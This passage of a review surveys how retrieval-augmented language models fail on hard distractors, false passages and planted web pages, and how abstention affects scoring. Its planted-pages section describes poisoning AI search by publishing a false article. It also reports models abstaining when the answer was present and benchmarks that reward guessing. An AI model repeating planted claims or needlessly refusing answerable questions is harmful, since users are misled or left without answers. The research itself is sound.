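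The gap between the first two columns is probably due in part to the first condition being easier. When the rest of the context is one repeated sentence about grass, the gold passage is the only other text, and a model could find it without knowing the question. Using any ordinary prose as filler removes that advantage. This matters for the next result, because Gao and colleagues' most striking curves start from the repeated sentence.

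### The share of hard distractors

Search results usually mix close and distant matches. Gao and colleagues raised the proportion of hard distractors from 0% to 100% in twelve steps while keeping the length fixed. The table shows accuracy (%) on Natural Questions at 128,000 tokens, with the repeated sentence filling the rest of the text.

| Model | 0% hard | 1% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 100% | Drop ratio |
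|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 29.5 | 23.0 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 85.5 | 76.0 | 72.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0 | 69.0 | 42.5 | 45.5 | 41.0 | 32.5 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 91.5 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 0.50 |

Most of the loss comes early. Llama-3.1-8B lost 14.5 points over the first tenth of the range and 10.5 over the other nine tenths. The last column measures this:

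drop ratio = (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 10%) / (accuracy at 0% − accuracy at 100%)

If accuracy fell linearly as the share of hard distractors rose, the first 10% of the range would cause 10% of the total loss, and the ratio would be 0.1. A ratio of 0.5 means half of the total loss has already happened when hard distractors make up a tenth of the text. Gao and colleagues quote 0.58 for Qwen2.5-7B in this setting, but their detailed results give 0.63 for that model and 0.58 for Llama-3.1-8B.

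Across all four models and four question sets, at this length and with the same filler, the ratio runs from 0.22 to 1.02, with a median of 0.67. (A ratio slightly above 1 means accuracy was a little lower at 10% than at 100%.) All sixteen values are above 0.1, which strongly supports an early drop. The largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, has the lowest values, 0.22 on PopQA and 0.32 on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on PopQA fell from 98.0% to 94.0% over the first tenth, then to 87.5% at a proportion of 20% and 80.0% at 100%. Its decline still comes early, but it is much more gradual than in the smaller models.

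This pattern does not hold in some other experiments. In a 4,000-token context, Llama-3.1-8B answered 89.0% of Natural Questions correctly with 0% hard distractors, 89.5% with 10% and 82.5% with 100%, so there was no early drop. With random passages as the weaker text at 64,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost 10.5 points on TriviaQA but only 0.5 points in the first tenth, a ratio of 0.05. When hard distractors replaced random passages on HotpotQA at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 69.0%, 67.0% and 69.5% at the same three shares. The random passages had already lowered its accuracy by 21 points, so replacing all of them with hard distractors lowered it no further. Its ratio of −4 is meaningless because the formula divides by a total loss of −0.5 points.

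The ratio is unreliable when the total loss is small. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 90%, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. A context that is 100% hard is the same whichever weaker text it replaced, so the two scores that Gao and colleagues report for such contexts give a rough check on the noise between runs. These scores differ by up to 2.5 points, while the total loss for Llama-3.1-8B at 4,000 tokens was only 6.5 points.

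Qwen2.5-7B's score of 91.0% on PopQA with only random passages at 128,000 tokens looks like a misprint. The model scores 74.5% at half that length, and 41.0% when 1% of the text comes from hard passages.

### Share or number?

A 128,000-token context holds about 1,000 passages of this size, so the first 10% is around 100 hard distractors, more than many systems would retrieve in total. In a 4,000-token context, the first 10% is only about three passages. This difference alone could explain why the early drop is so clear in long contexts and often missing in short ones.

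It is possible to separate the two by holding the number constant. About 30 hard distractors fill an entire 4,000-token context, and the same number makes up about 3% of a 128,000-token one. On Natural Questions, with the repeated sentence as filler, the losses were:

| Model | 30 distractors in 4,000 tokens (points lost) | 30 distractors in 128,000 tokens (points lost) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.5 | 26.0 |
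| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.0 | 8.5 |

The wrong passages' share of the text differs by a factor of about thirty, but the losses are similar, and somewhat larger in the long context. Chroma's planted distractors also did more harm as filler was added around them. The number of convincing wrong passages therefore seems to predict the damage better than their share of the text. If a company's search returns three near-copies of the right clause, they may still cause errors even if they make up only 1% of the context.

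Gao and colleagues attribute the whole shape of the curve to how a model's attention spreads over the text, but passage quality could also help explain the flat part. A keyword search has to go far down its ranking to find 1,000 hard distractors for one question, and Amiraz and colleagues found that lower-ranked passages distract less. If the contexts with a low proportion of hard distractors contained mostly top-ranked passages, the distractors added at higher proportions would have been weaker. Gao and colleagues describe sampling the distractors but do not say from which ranks.

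In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested small numbers of distractors. They used a version of nanochat with 1.9 billion parameters, trained on a fully public collection of web pages, so they could select questions whose answers had definitely appeared in its training data. Given only the answer passage, the model correctly answered 49.2% of the questions selected from Natural Questions. Accuracy fell to 44.7% with one distractor and 37.8% with four. The first distractor lowered accuracy by 4.5 points and the next three by an average of 2.3 points each, so later distractors again did less harm on average than the first.

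These figures are for prompts with the answer passage furthest from the question. The model did best when the answer passage was right next to the question and worst when it was between distractors. It scored 22.6% with no passages at all and 19.4% with a distractor but no answer passage, so the distractor made it slightly worse at answering from its training data.

Gu and colleagues did not test filler of the same length, so the extra text itself may account for some of the decline. Their distractors may also have been fairly weak. They cut a random 200-word excerpt from each of the top search results that lacked the answer, and the excerpt may not have included the part that matched the question. A model this small is also a poor guide to commercial models, which start from much higher accuracy.

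### Whole documents

Companies often give a model entire reports, which are much longer than the hundred-word passages that are convenient for experiments. Luo and colleagues took 270 questions about 85 long documents and surrounded each source document with two or four others. The hard distractors were real documents on the same subject. The researchers found them by searching, then checked them for the answer, first with a language model and then by hand. The random distractors were the hard distractors from other questions, so both groups contained the same sort of document, 10 to 40 pages long. The table gives accuracy (%) as judged by a model.

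| Model | Source alone | 2 hard | 2 random | 4 hard | 4 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| gemini-3.5-flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| grok-4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

For gpt-5-mini, hard distractors lowered the score by 3.0 points more than random ones with two documents and by 4.1 points more with four. The difference is statistically significant when pooled over both sizes (p = 0.016). Random documents barely affected this model, even though four of them roughly tripled the length of the text. The results for the other two models are less clear. Scores were lower with hard distractors than with random ones in four of the table's six comparisons, and slightly higher in the other two. Gemini's scores hardly declined.

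These effects are much smaller than those in the experiments with short passages. One likely reason is that there are at most four other documents, and even one on the same subject may not contain a figure that could pass for the answer. The contexts also differ in length. The median context with four hard distractors had about 383,000 characters, roughly 95,000 tokens, compared with 362,000 characters for four random ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of similarity from that of length.

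The benchmark includes every document as text, page images and PDF files, but the distractor results are for text only. A source with several distractors often exceeded providers' size limits for images and PDFs. The results therefore don't show whether page layout, such as a letterhead or a stamp, would help a model tell two documents apart.

Near-identical records are a harder case than documents that share a subject. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports a test by the company Seekr on US Treasury financial statements. Statements from different years have the same layout and line items and differ only in their figures and dates. Seekr asked Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B 80 questions. With only the correct statement in the context, Llama answered 95.0% correctly and Qwen 92.5%. When statements from other years were added, accuracy fell to 85.0% for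 Llama and 87.5% for Qwen.

In a third condition, a search over all the statements chose what the models saw. Of the questions they answered, Llama got 37.1% right and Qwen 30.4%. According to Sugue, most of this drop came from the search selecting the wrong record, while the losses of 10 and 5 points in the second condition happened with the right one present. Seekr used attribution, a method for tracking which source shaped an answer, to find cases where the model had the right statement but relied on another. Sugue doesn't describe how the method works or how often the models abstained.

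The supply agreement and its superseded draft are the same sort of pair. A search for the notice period may return only the draft, which leaves the model without the correct figure. If the search returns both, the model can still pick the wrong figure.

### Question samples and judges

Seekr's two drops are net losses of eight questions for Llama and four for Qwen. Even if Qwen lost four questions and gained none, chance alone would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. The drops are in the same direction as those in the other studies, but these counts are too small for "5 points" to be a reliable estimate of how much similar records lower accuracy.

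Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, tested how much results depend on the choice of questions by drawing repeated subsets of several sizes and comparing their trends. The choice was a major source of variation, and small sets could hide or exaggerate an effect of passage order. The study offers a procedure for finding how many questions give a stable trend while keeping the experiment to a manageable size. It examines passage order and context size, not the strength of distractors, but differences of a few points between types of distractor are just as sensitive to the choice of questions.

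Gabín and colleagues also re-examined a recent industry study of RAG and traced discrepancies to its narrow coverage of questions and its reliance on model judges. The results in *MUDDLE* also depend on the grading method. With four documents, the judge's scores for gpt-5-mini were 4.1 points lower among hard distractors than among random ones. The gap was 0.7 points by F1, and by exact match the model did about a point better among the hard distractors. For grok-4.3 with two documents, the judge's scores were almost the same, but F1 was nearly 10 points lower among the hard distractors. Luo and colleagues have good reason to prefer the judge, since word-overlap scores are lower for long answers and Grok's were very long. Still, a gap is weaker evidence when its size or direction depends on the grading method.

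The judges also followed different rules. Gao and colleagues gave their judge the gold passage and told it to reject answers that added false information. Luo and colleagues gave theirs only the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and it counted every abstention as wrong. Neither study reports abstentions separately from wrong answers, so their accuracy figures can't show whether hard distractors made a model abstain or state something false.

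Gabín and colleagues also found that the effects of passage order and context size depend strongly on the model and the quality of the search, and that conclusions from idealised experiments do not always hold in working systems. Gao, Luo and their colleagues guaranteed that the gold passage was in the context, but in Seekr's full search, the absence of that passage caused most of the damage.

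## Passages that assert a false answer, in experiments and in live search

How a model should treat a misleading passage, such as the manager's email that gives the notice period as sixty days, depends on what other information the model has.

A passage may contradict something the model learned in training. Suppose a leaflet states a maximum dose for a common drug that is ten times the real one. Someone who asks how much is safe to take needs the real maximum, preferably with a warning about the leaflet. But a proofreader who asks what maximum the leaflet gives needs the leaflet's figure, even though it is false.

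The passage may also contradict a true one in the same context. The email is in the same file as the signed agreement, so the correct answer is ninety days, and a careful response would also mention the email. If nothing shows which of two passages to trust, the model should report that they disagree.

If a search returns only the email with the false figure, the model can't find out that sixty days is wrong. It should still attribute the figure to the email and point out that the agreement is missing, instead of stating sixty days as a fact.

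### Against what the model learned in training

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested the first case on six models that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers had GPT-4o write 1,294 questions from pages about drug doses, Olympic records, news, dates, names and places. Each model answered first without any text, which gave its *prior answer*, and then with an excerpt from the source page, either intact or with the correct value changed. To change the values, the researchers multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and replaced names with alternatives ranging from near matches to jokes.

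The first three columns of figures cover questions a model had answered correctly from memory before it saw a false passage. The last column covers questions it had answered wrongly before it saw a true passage.

| Model | Followed the false passage (%) | Kept its correct answer (%) | Gave another answer (%) | Followed the true passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
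| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed true passages equally often, but GPT-4o followed false ones almost twice as often. So Claude Opus wasn't just more stubborn. It was better at telling when to trust the text. (Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus and 30.4% for GPT-4o. These are half the rates in the table, apparently because they count both kinds of question in the denominator.)

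Trusting the text is still a sensible default when most of it is true. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly from memory and 94.1% when given an intact excerpt. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would do better by ignoring all of the passages only if more than about 60% of them were false.

The rates also depend on the mix of errors, because models followed a passage less often the further its value was from their prior answer. For a question about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, the source page gives 30 mg, and GPT-4o's prior answer was 20 mg. When the excerpt gave 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when it gave 300 mg, GPT-4o went back to 20 mg. It also accepted "Sandra Gumulya" as the name of a tennis player called Sandy Gumulya but rejected "Sandy Bubbleyumya". A model is therefore more likely to repeat a slightly wrong dose than an absurd one, and the user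 is probably less likely to notice the error.

A model's confidence in its prior answer had a weaker effect. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of that answer. When that probability was 10 percentage points higher, models followed the passage 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject. GPT-4 also followed passages less often when invited in the prompt to use its own judgement than when instructed to rely strictly on the text.

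The researchers then tried using confidence to choose between the prior answer and the new one. They ranked the prior answer's confidence among prior answers and the new answer's confidence among answers given with text, and kept the prior answer if it ranked higher. GPT-4o then followed false passages about a third as often as before. But when the passage was right, it kept a wrong prior answer about 17% of the time, up from 4%.

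Adding four more documents on similar subjects reduced how often the models followed the false passage, from 58.2% to 38.3% for GPT-4o and from 28.7% to 23.7% for Claude Opus. (The single-document rates differ slightly from the table's.) Some of the added documents may have contained the true value. But adding them had a comparable drawback. When the original document was correct, the extra ones distracted Claude Opus from good evidence and lowered its accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%.

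*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) instead counted the false answer as correct in one of its three tasks, because the prompt told the tested models to use only the information in the text. For each school science question in this task, a language model wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a false answer, for example that wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without any text, but with the invented evidence it gave the expected false answer only 47.5% of the time. People gave the expected answer 95% of the time on a subset of the questions.

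A model that always followed the text would score perfectly on this task and get zero on the ClashEval questions that pair a false passage with a correct prior answer. Interpreting either score therefore requires knowing what the model was instructed to do. GPT-4o followed false text less often here than in ClashEval, even though the instruction was stricter. This fits the finding about confidence, since models' confidence is probably higher on questions about wood and magnets than on questions about Olympic records. The multiple-choice format may also have affected the result.

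Unlike either of these tests, *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates the effect of a false claim from the effect of extra text, using three newer models. A false passage relevant to the question lowered accuracy for every model on every task, by 12 to 43 points. Filler, irrelevant truths and irrelevant falsehoods changed it by at most 6 points, except that GLM-4.7 lost 19 points on ethics questions after reading an irrelevant falsehood. A relevant true passage raised accuracy. The false passage's rhetorical style had little effect, changing the odds of an error by no more than about a third compared with a plain statement of the same kind.

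### Against a true passage in the same context

In another of their tasks, Ming and colleagues put an ordinary passage next to an altered copy that supported a different answer. They told the models to answer "conflict" if the text contained conflicting information. OpenAI's GPT-4 models did so in about 89% of cases on average, but Microsoft's small Phi-3 models did so in only 5.8%.

When the text contained no conflict, the instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how often a user's documents contain conflicting claims.

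Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, reused these pairs but counted a response as correct only if it gave the original answer and left out the false one. GPT-4o-mini did worse with both passages (21.0%) than with none (31.0%). Llama-3.3-70B scored about the same with both passages as with none (27.3% and 26.7%), while Qwen2.5-72B did better with them (38.5% and 26.4%).

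This scoring is harsh because a model failed if it reported both answers, even though only outside knowledge could show which passage was true. Under Ming and colleagues' rules, reporting the conflict would have been correct.

Wang and colleagues also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions in which some disagreements between documents are legitimate. For example, a good response to "When was Michael Jordan born?" gives both 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor of the same name. If a third document gives 1998 for the basketball player, the response should leave that out. Each question comes with an average of 5.5 short documents. Up to two have the right answer swapped for a plausible wrong one, and up to two more are irrelevant.

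Llama-3.3-70B had the best score from a single ordinary prompt, 32.6%. The false documents can't have caused all the failures, because a response also fails if it omits a valid answer. The same model scored 54.2% on a related set with ambiguous names but no planted falsehoods.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two valid answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents that promoted the same false answer. Llama's score fell by 46%. With three added, the false answer had three times as much support as either valid one, so a model that picks the answer with the most support would get the question wrong. Even without false documents, the score fell by up to 8% when one valid answer had three documents and the other had one, which the researchers attribute to models dropping the answer with less support.

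Word-swapped documents can also be artificially easy. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a Chinese-English version of RAMDocs and a method that extracts an answer from each document, then groups the answers by fixed rules. The method beat a single prompt on the original documents. But a program that extracted answers using only rules got a perfect score on them, which means the documents followed a rigid template. When the researchers reworded the documents more naturally, their method did worse than a single prompt.

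A person faced with two conflicting documents would also look at where each came from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether models do this, using 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, places and products. The two tables in a pair were identical except for one value, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two values. The researchers then attributed each table to an invented source and measured the change:

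source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Here P(A | ...) is the probability that the model picks the value in table A. A positive result means table A's source added more support than table B's. Because the facts are invented, the model's memory can't affect the choice. Showing every pair in both orders keeps position from biasing the average.

All 13 open models preferred a table with a source to one without. When both tables had a source, the overall ranking put government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both agencies and newspapers to either of the other two. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. However, repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference, so a false claim copied across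 several websites could outweigh a single official page.

Without sources, nothing in the tables shows which value is right. Yet when Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, most models still put most of their probability on one of the two values.

### Planted pages and search agents

Anyone who can publish a web page or add a file to a shared collection can put a false passage where a search may find it. Two studies from 2026 measured what happens when a search agent (a model that runs its own searches and decides what to read) encounters such a passage.

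Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 linked articles on 77 websites and wrote 587 questions about them. They removed any question that GPT-5 could answer without searching. They tested six OpenAI models as search agents. Each attempted every question ten times with ordinary search results and ten times with one extra false article at the top of the first results page. The two smallest models failed almost completely in both conditions. The table gives accuracy for the other four.

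| Model | Ordinary results (%) | One false article on top (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1 | 18.2 |
| o3 | 48.4 | 16.7 |
| o1 | 39.0 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 3.8 |

The agents could find several independent articles supporting each true claim, while the planted claims usually appeared in only one. They could search and read up to 100 times, but GPT-5 did so an average of 6.6 times with the false article present and 6.5 times without it. The contradiction evidently didn't lead it to search more. The models also reported high confidence in their wrong answers.

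People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and covered only one world, but it confirms that a careful reader could still answer the questions.

Shah and Ozgur suggest that agents rely too heavily on whatever ranks first. But they tested only the top position, and the extra article was written specifically for the topic of the question, so its relevance could explain the damage just as well.

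Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, varied where misleading documents appeared in the search results of Deep Research agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Ranking these documents low gave almost no protection. Averaged over six combinations of agent software and model, the agents endorsed the false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when the misleading documents came first, 65.5% when they were spread out, and 64.5% when they came last. Timing mattered more. The agents adopted the conclusion much more often if a misleading document arrived just before they wrote the final report than if it arrived at the start or midway.

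Across all the systems in the study, including Google's Gemini Deep Research, a single misleading document raised the average rate at which reports presented an invented conclusion as their own from 0% to 54.7%. Reports that only quoted or rebutted the conclusion did not count. The 0% isn't surprising, because an agent was unlikely to reach an invented conclusion unaided.

Some of the conclusions contradicted authoritative sources, while others described a method or event that doesn't exist. An agent may find nothing that contradicts an invented method, so the only warning sign is that no other source mentions it. Ming and colleagues had already found that models readily follow fabricated passages when nothing contradicts them. Cohere's Command R gave the expected answer for 88% of the altered passages when they were shown alone, and for 81% of the originals.

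Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search had each classified it as false. Three of those five models also powered the agents. These models rejected a document when asked to check it, but often relied on it in the middle of a long task. The filter removed the most convincing documents, so the agents might otherwise have relied on false documents even more often. Telling the agents to verify their evidence, or having a second agent check the finished report, reduced this reliance but did not eliminate it.

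Adding more misleading documents after the first made no consistent difference. Differences in the setup may explain why this seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result. In RAMDocs, the false documents appeared alongside true ones that answered the same short question, so each extra false document could make the model more likely to choose the false answer. In a research task, there may have been no document contradicting the first misleading one.

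How often models adopted a document's false answer varied with the authority of the institution named as its publisher, and with whether the document looked like a research paper, a news story, a blog or a social media post. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* found that the style in which a claim was worded had almost no effect. Models may be fairly insensitive to tone but still respond to signs of who published something.

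True documents can mislead search agents too. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, planted documents with accurate evidence about a slightly different question. Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 model-benchmark pairs, and by 17.3 points at most. These losses are much smaller than GPT-5's 46.9-point loss in Shah and Ozgur's test, which may be because a false answer to the actual question does more harm than a true answer to a similar one. But the agents and questions also differed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

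In published tests, a single planted document changed a large share of answers. But Shah and Ozgur put that document directly into the search results, as did Zhu and colleagues. On the open web, an attacker would first have to get the page into the results, and these success rates don't account for that step.

### An invented article on the live web

In February 2026, BBC journalist Germain posted an article on his personal website that falsely named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters (*I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, 2026). The article, which took 20 minutes to write, cited a nonexistent 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship and ranked invented reporters alongside real ones who had given permission. Less than a day later, the Gemini app, the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results, and ChatGPT were repeating its claims when people asked about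 the subject. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that only Anthropic's Claude did not repeat them.

This false passage had no competing sources, since nobody else had ranked reporters by how many hot dogs they can eat. A good assistant could have replied that the only source was the winner's own website.

In an earlier case, in 2024, Google's AI summaries recommended eating rocks and putting glue on pizza. Wu and colleagues attributed this to mistaken or satirical web pages. Germain reports that a growing number of people now use the same trick he did.

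A test like his can show that something is possible and leaves little doubt about the cause. The championship was made up, so the assistants could only have learned about it from his page. They must have found the page through search, because developers don't retrain a model within a day.

A single frivolous question can't show how often assistants repeat claims from false pages, especially on topics where many reliable pages compete with the false one. It also can't rank the products, because Claude may have distrusted the article, or its search may not have returned it.

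Repeating the test is no longer informative, because news coverage of the experiment is now online too. After Schneier (2026) discussed the experiment in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post on his security blog, an anonymous reader asked xAI's Grok about it and posted the reply on 25 February. The reply named Germain as the reigning champion and explained that he had made it all up.

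## Abstaining or answering wrongly: how models differ

If a model misses a ninety-day clause in a supply file, its accuracy score is the same whether it abstains or confidently answers "thirty days." Other scores subtract points for wrong answers but not for abstentions, and the size of the penalty can change which model ranks first.

### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the company tries two models on 100 questions that its files answer.

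| Model | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 25 | 5 | 65 |
| Model B | 78 | 2 | 20 | 58 |

Model B is more accurate. But if a right answer earns a point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs a point, Model A wins by 65 to 58. When a wrong answer costs *c* points, the scores are:

Model A = 70 − 5*c*

Model B = 78 − 20*c*

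Model B answers 23 more questions than Model A, with 8 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones, so right answers make up only about 35% of the increase. The two models tie when *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 8/15, or about 0.53. The company should pick Model B if the penalty is lower than that and Model A if it is higher.

It also helps to know what share of a model's failures are wrong answers:

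wrong share of failures = wrong answers / (wrong answers + abstentions)

The share of failures that were wrong answers rather than abstentions is 17% for Model A (5 of 30) and 91% for Model B (20 of 22). This share doesn't measure how often a model fails. A model that failed on only two questions and answered both wrongly would have a share of 100%, but it would have given fewer wrong answers than Model A.

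### Failures with four distractors

Chroma examined how models failed when the text contained the needle about a college classmate's advice and all four distractors. The "worst advice" and high-school distractors appeared most often in the wrong answers.

Claude models had the lowest rates of wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were especially cautious and often said that no answer could be found. GPT models had the highest rates and often gave wrong answers confidently. The Gemini and Qwen models fell in between. GPT-4o behaved similarly in the decoy test by Ghaffari and colleagues, where every wrong answer it gave was a decoy's value.

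Abstaining was also a mistake, because the needle was always present. A user who believes that no answer can be found may stop looking.

The direction of the difference between Claude and GPT models is clear, but Chroma shows the rates only in charts. The comparison is also based on few failures. Each model had 88 prompts with this needle, haystack and set of distractors, so a model that failed on a quarter of them would contribute only 22 failures, all on the same question.

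### Abstaining when the answer is there

Another of Chroma's experiments shows a drawback of caution. It used LongMemEval, a benchmark of questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. Some questions ask for a fact that has since changed, some ask about the timing of events, and others require combining several conversations. Chroma removed 38 ambiguous or unanswerable questions, leaving 306.

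Each model answered every question twice, once with a full prompt containing the whole chat history (about 113,000 tokens on average) and once with a focused prompt containing only the parts needed for the answer (about 300 tokens).

All the models did better on the focused version, and the gap was largest for the Claude models. Chroma attributes much of Claude's gap to abstentions. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 abstained so readily that they did worse on the full version than older Claude models. One question asked how many days passed between a gardening workshop and planting some tomato saplings. The chat history contained both dates, which were six days apart, but Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not provide them.

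Claude models' tendency to abstain made them look best in the analysis of failures, but it also widened their gap on LongMemEval, where an abstention scores no better than a wrong answer. Every remaining question in the test had an answer, so every abstention was a mistake. Chroma doesn't report how many abstentions and wrong answers there were, so readers can't work out which model family would score highest if wrong answers were penalized more than abstentions.

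Some models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. Turning it on raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

LongMemEval is not a controlled test of distractors. Most of each chat history is unrelated to the question, and only some of it looks relevant. Chroma removed the distractors and the plainly unrelated text together, so the gap in scores combines the effects of distractors and length.

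### When the context lacks the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies what models do when the context lacks the answer. To identify these cases, the paper defines a context as sufficient for a question if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the context.

For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

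The supply file is sufficient because the heading "superseded" rules out the draft. Two conflicting clauses without headings or dates would be insufficient. But a search that returned only the manager's email would count as sufficient, since the email gives a plausible notice period. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true, so checking for sufficiency won't detect a misleading passage.

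Joren and colleagues had people label 115 pairs of questions and contexts. They made the set difficult by including text closely related to the question that did not answer it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, agreed with the human labels 93% of the time. Checking only whether the context contained an accepted answer matched the labels 81% of the time.

Five models from 2024 then answered the questions. The table uses the human labels and gives separate percentages for the 63 questions with sufficient context and the 52 without.

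| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
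| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

With sufficient context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained more often than the other models and was rarely wrong, a pattern Chroma later found in its successors. But with insufficient context, it gave a wrong answer more than twice as often as GPT-4o.

The counts are small. Claude gave 2 wrong answers to GPT-4o's 8 when the context was sufficient, and 19 to GPT-4o's 8 when it was not. On three larger question sets, Claude abstained more than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro when the context was insufficient, so the order of the models also depends on the questions.

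Joren and colleagues also found that adding retrieved text cut the abstention rate from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is welcome, because the text often contained the answer. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all may also make a model more confident, but they did not test this.

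### Choosing which questions to answer

On the larger question sets, the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose context was insufficient. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, and sometimes they filled in a missing step or guessed correctly on a yes-or-no question. A system that refused to answer whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

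Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence:

1. The model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. A commercial model gives its two most likely answers with a probability for each. An open model produces 20 answers and then judges repeatedly whether they are correct.
2. A smaller model, FLAMe, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient.
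3. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, combines the two into one score that predicts whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system gives the answer only if the score passes a threshold, which the operator can set.

With a stricter threshold, a model answers fewer questions but gets a larger share of them right. Compared with using confidence alone, adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on the attempted questions by up to about 10%, with the largest gains for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA. The label did not help Gemma on Musique, a set of multi-step questions. Gemma got only 18.4% of those questions right, and its confidence alone predicted most of the errors.

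FLAMe could wrongly label a long text insufficient when the evidence is spread across it. It processes the context in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole context sufficient if any single chunk is. If half the evidence is on page 30 and the other half on page 140, no single chunk is sufficient.

### Grading that rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that one reason models give confident wrong answers is that developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average. Abstaining earns nothing, so even a wild guess scores better on average. OpenAI's summary for general readers, also titled *Why language models hallucinate*, compares this to a multiple-choice exam in which a blank answer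 always scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its rubric an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer containing invented details. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still helps a model's score when the search finds nothing useful.

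Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and to deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A threshold of 0.5 makes a wrong answer cost 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 makes it cost 9. (At 0.75 the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.)

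In the example, the two models tie at a penalty of 0.53 points, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.35 and matches the 35% of Model B's extra answers that are right. At a threshold of 0.9, Model A would score 25 and Model B would score −102, so Model B would do better to abstain on every question.

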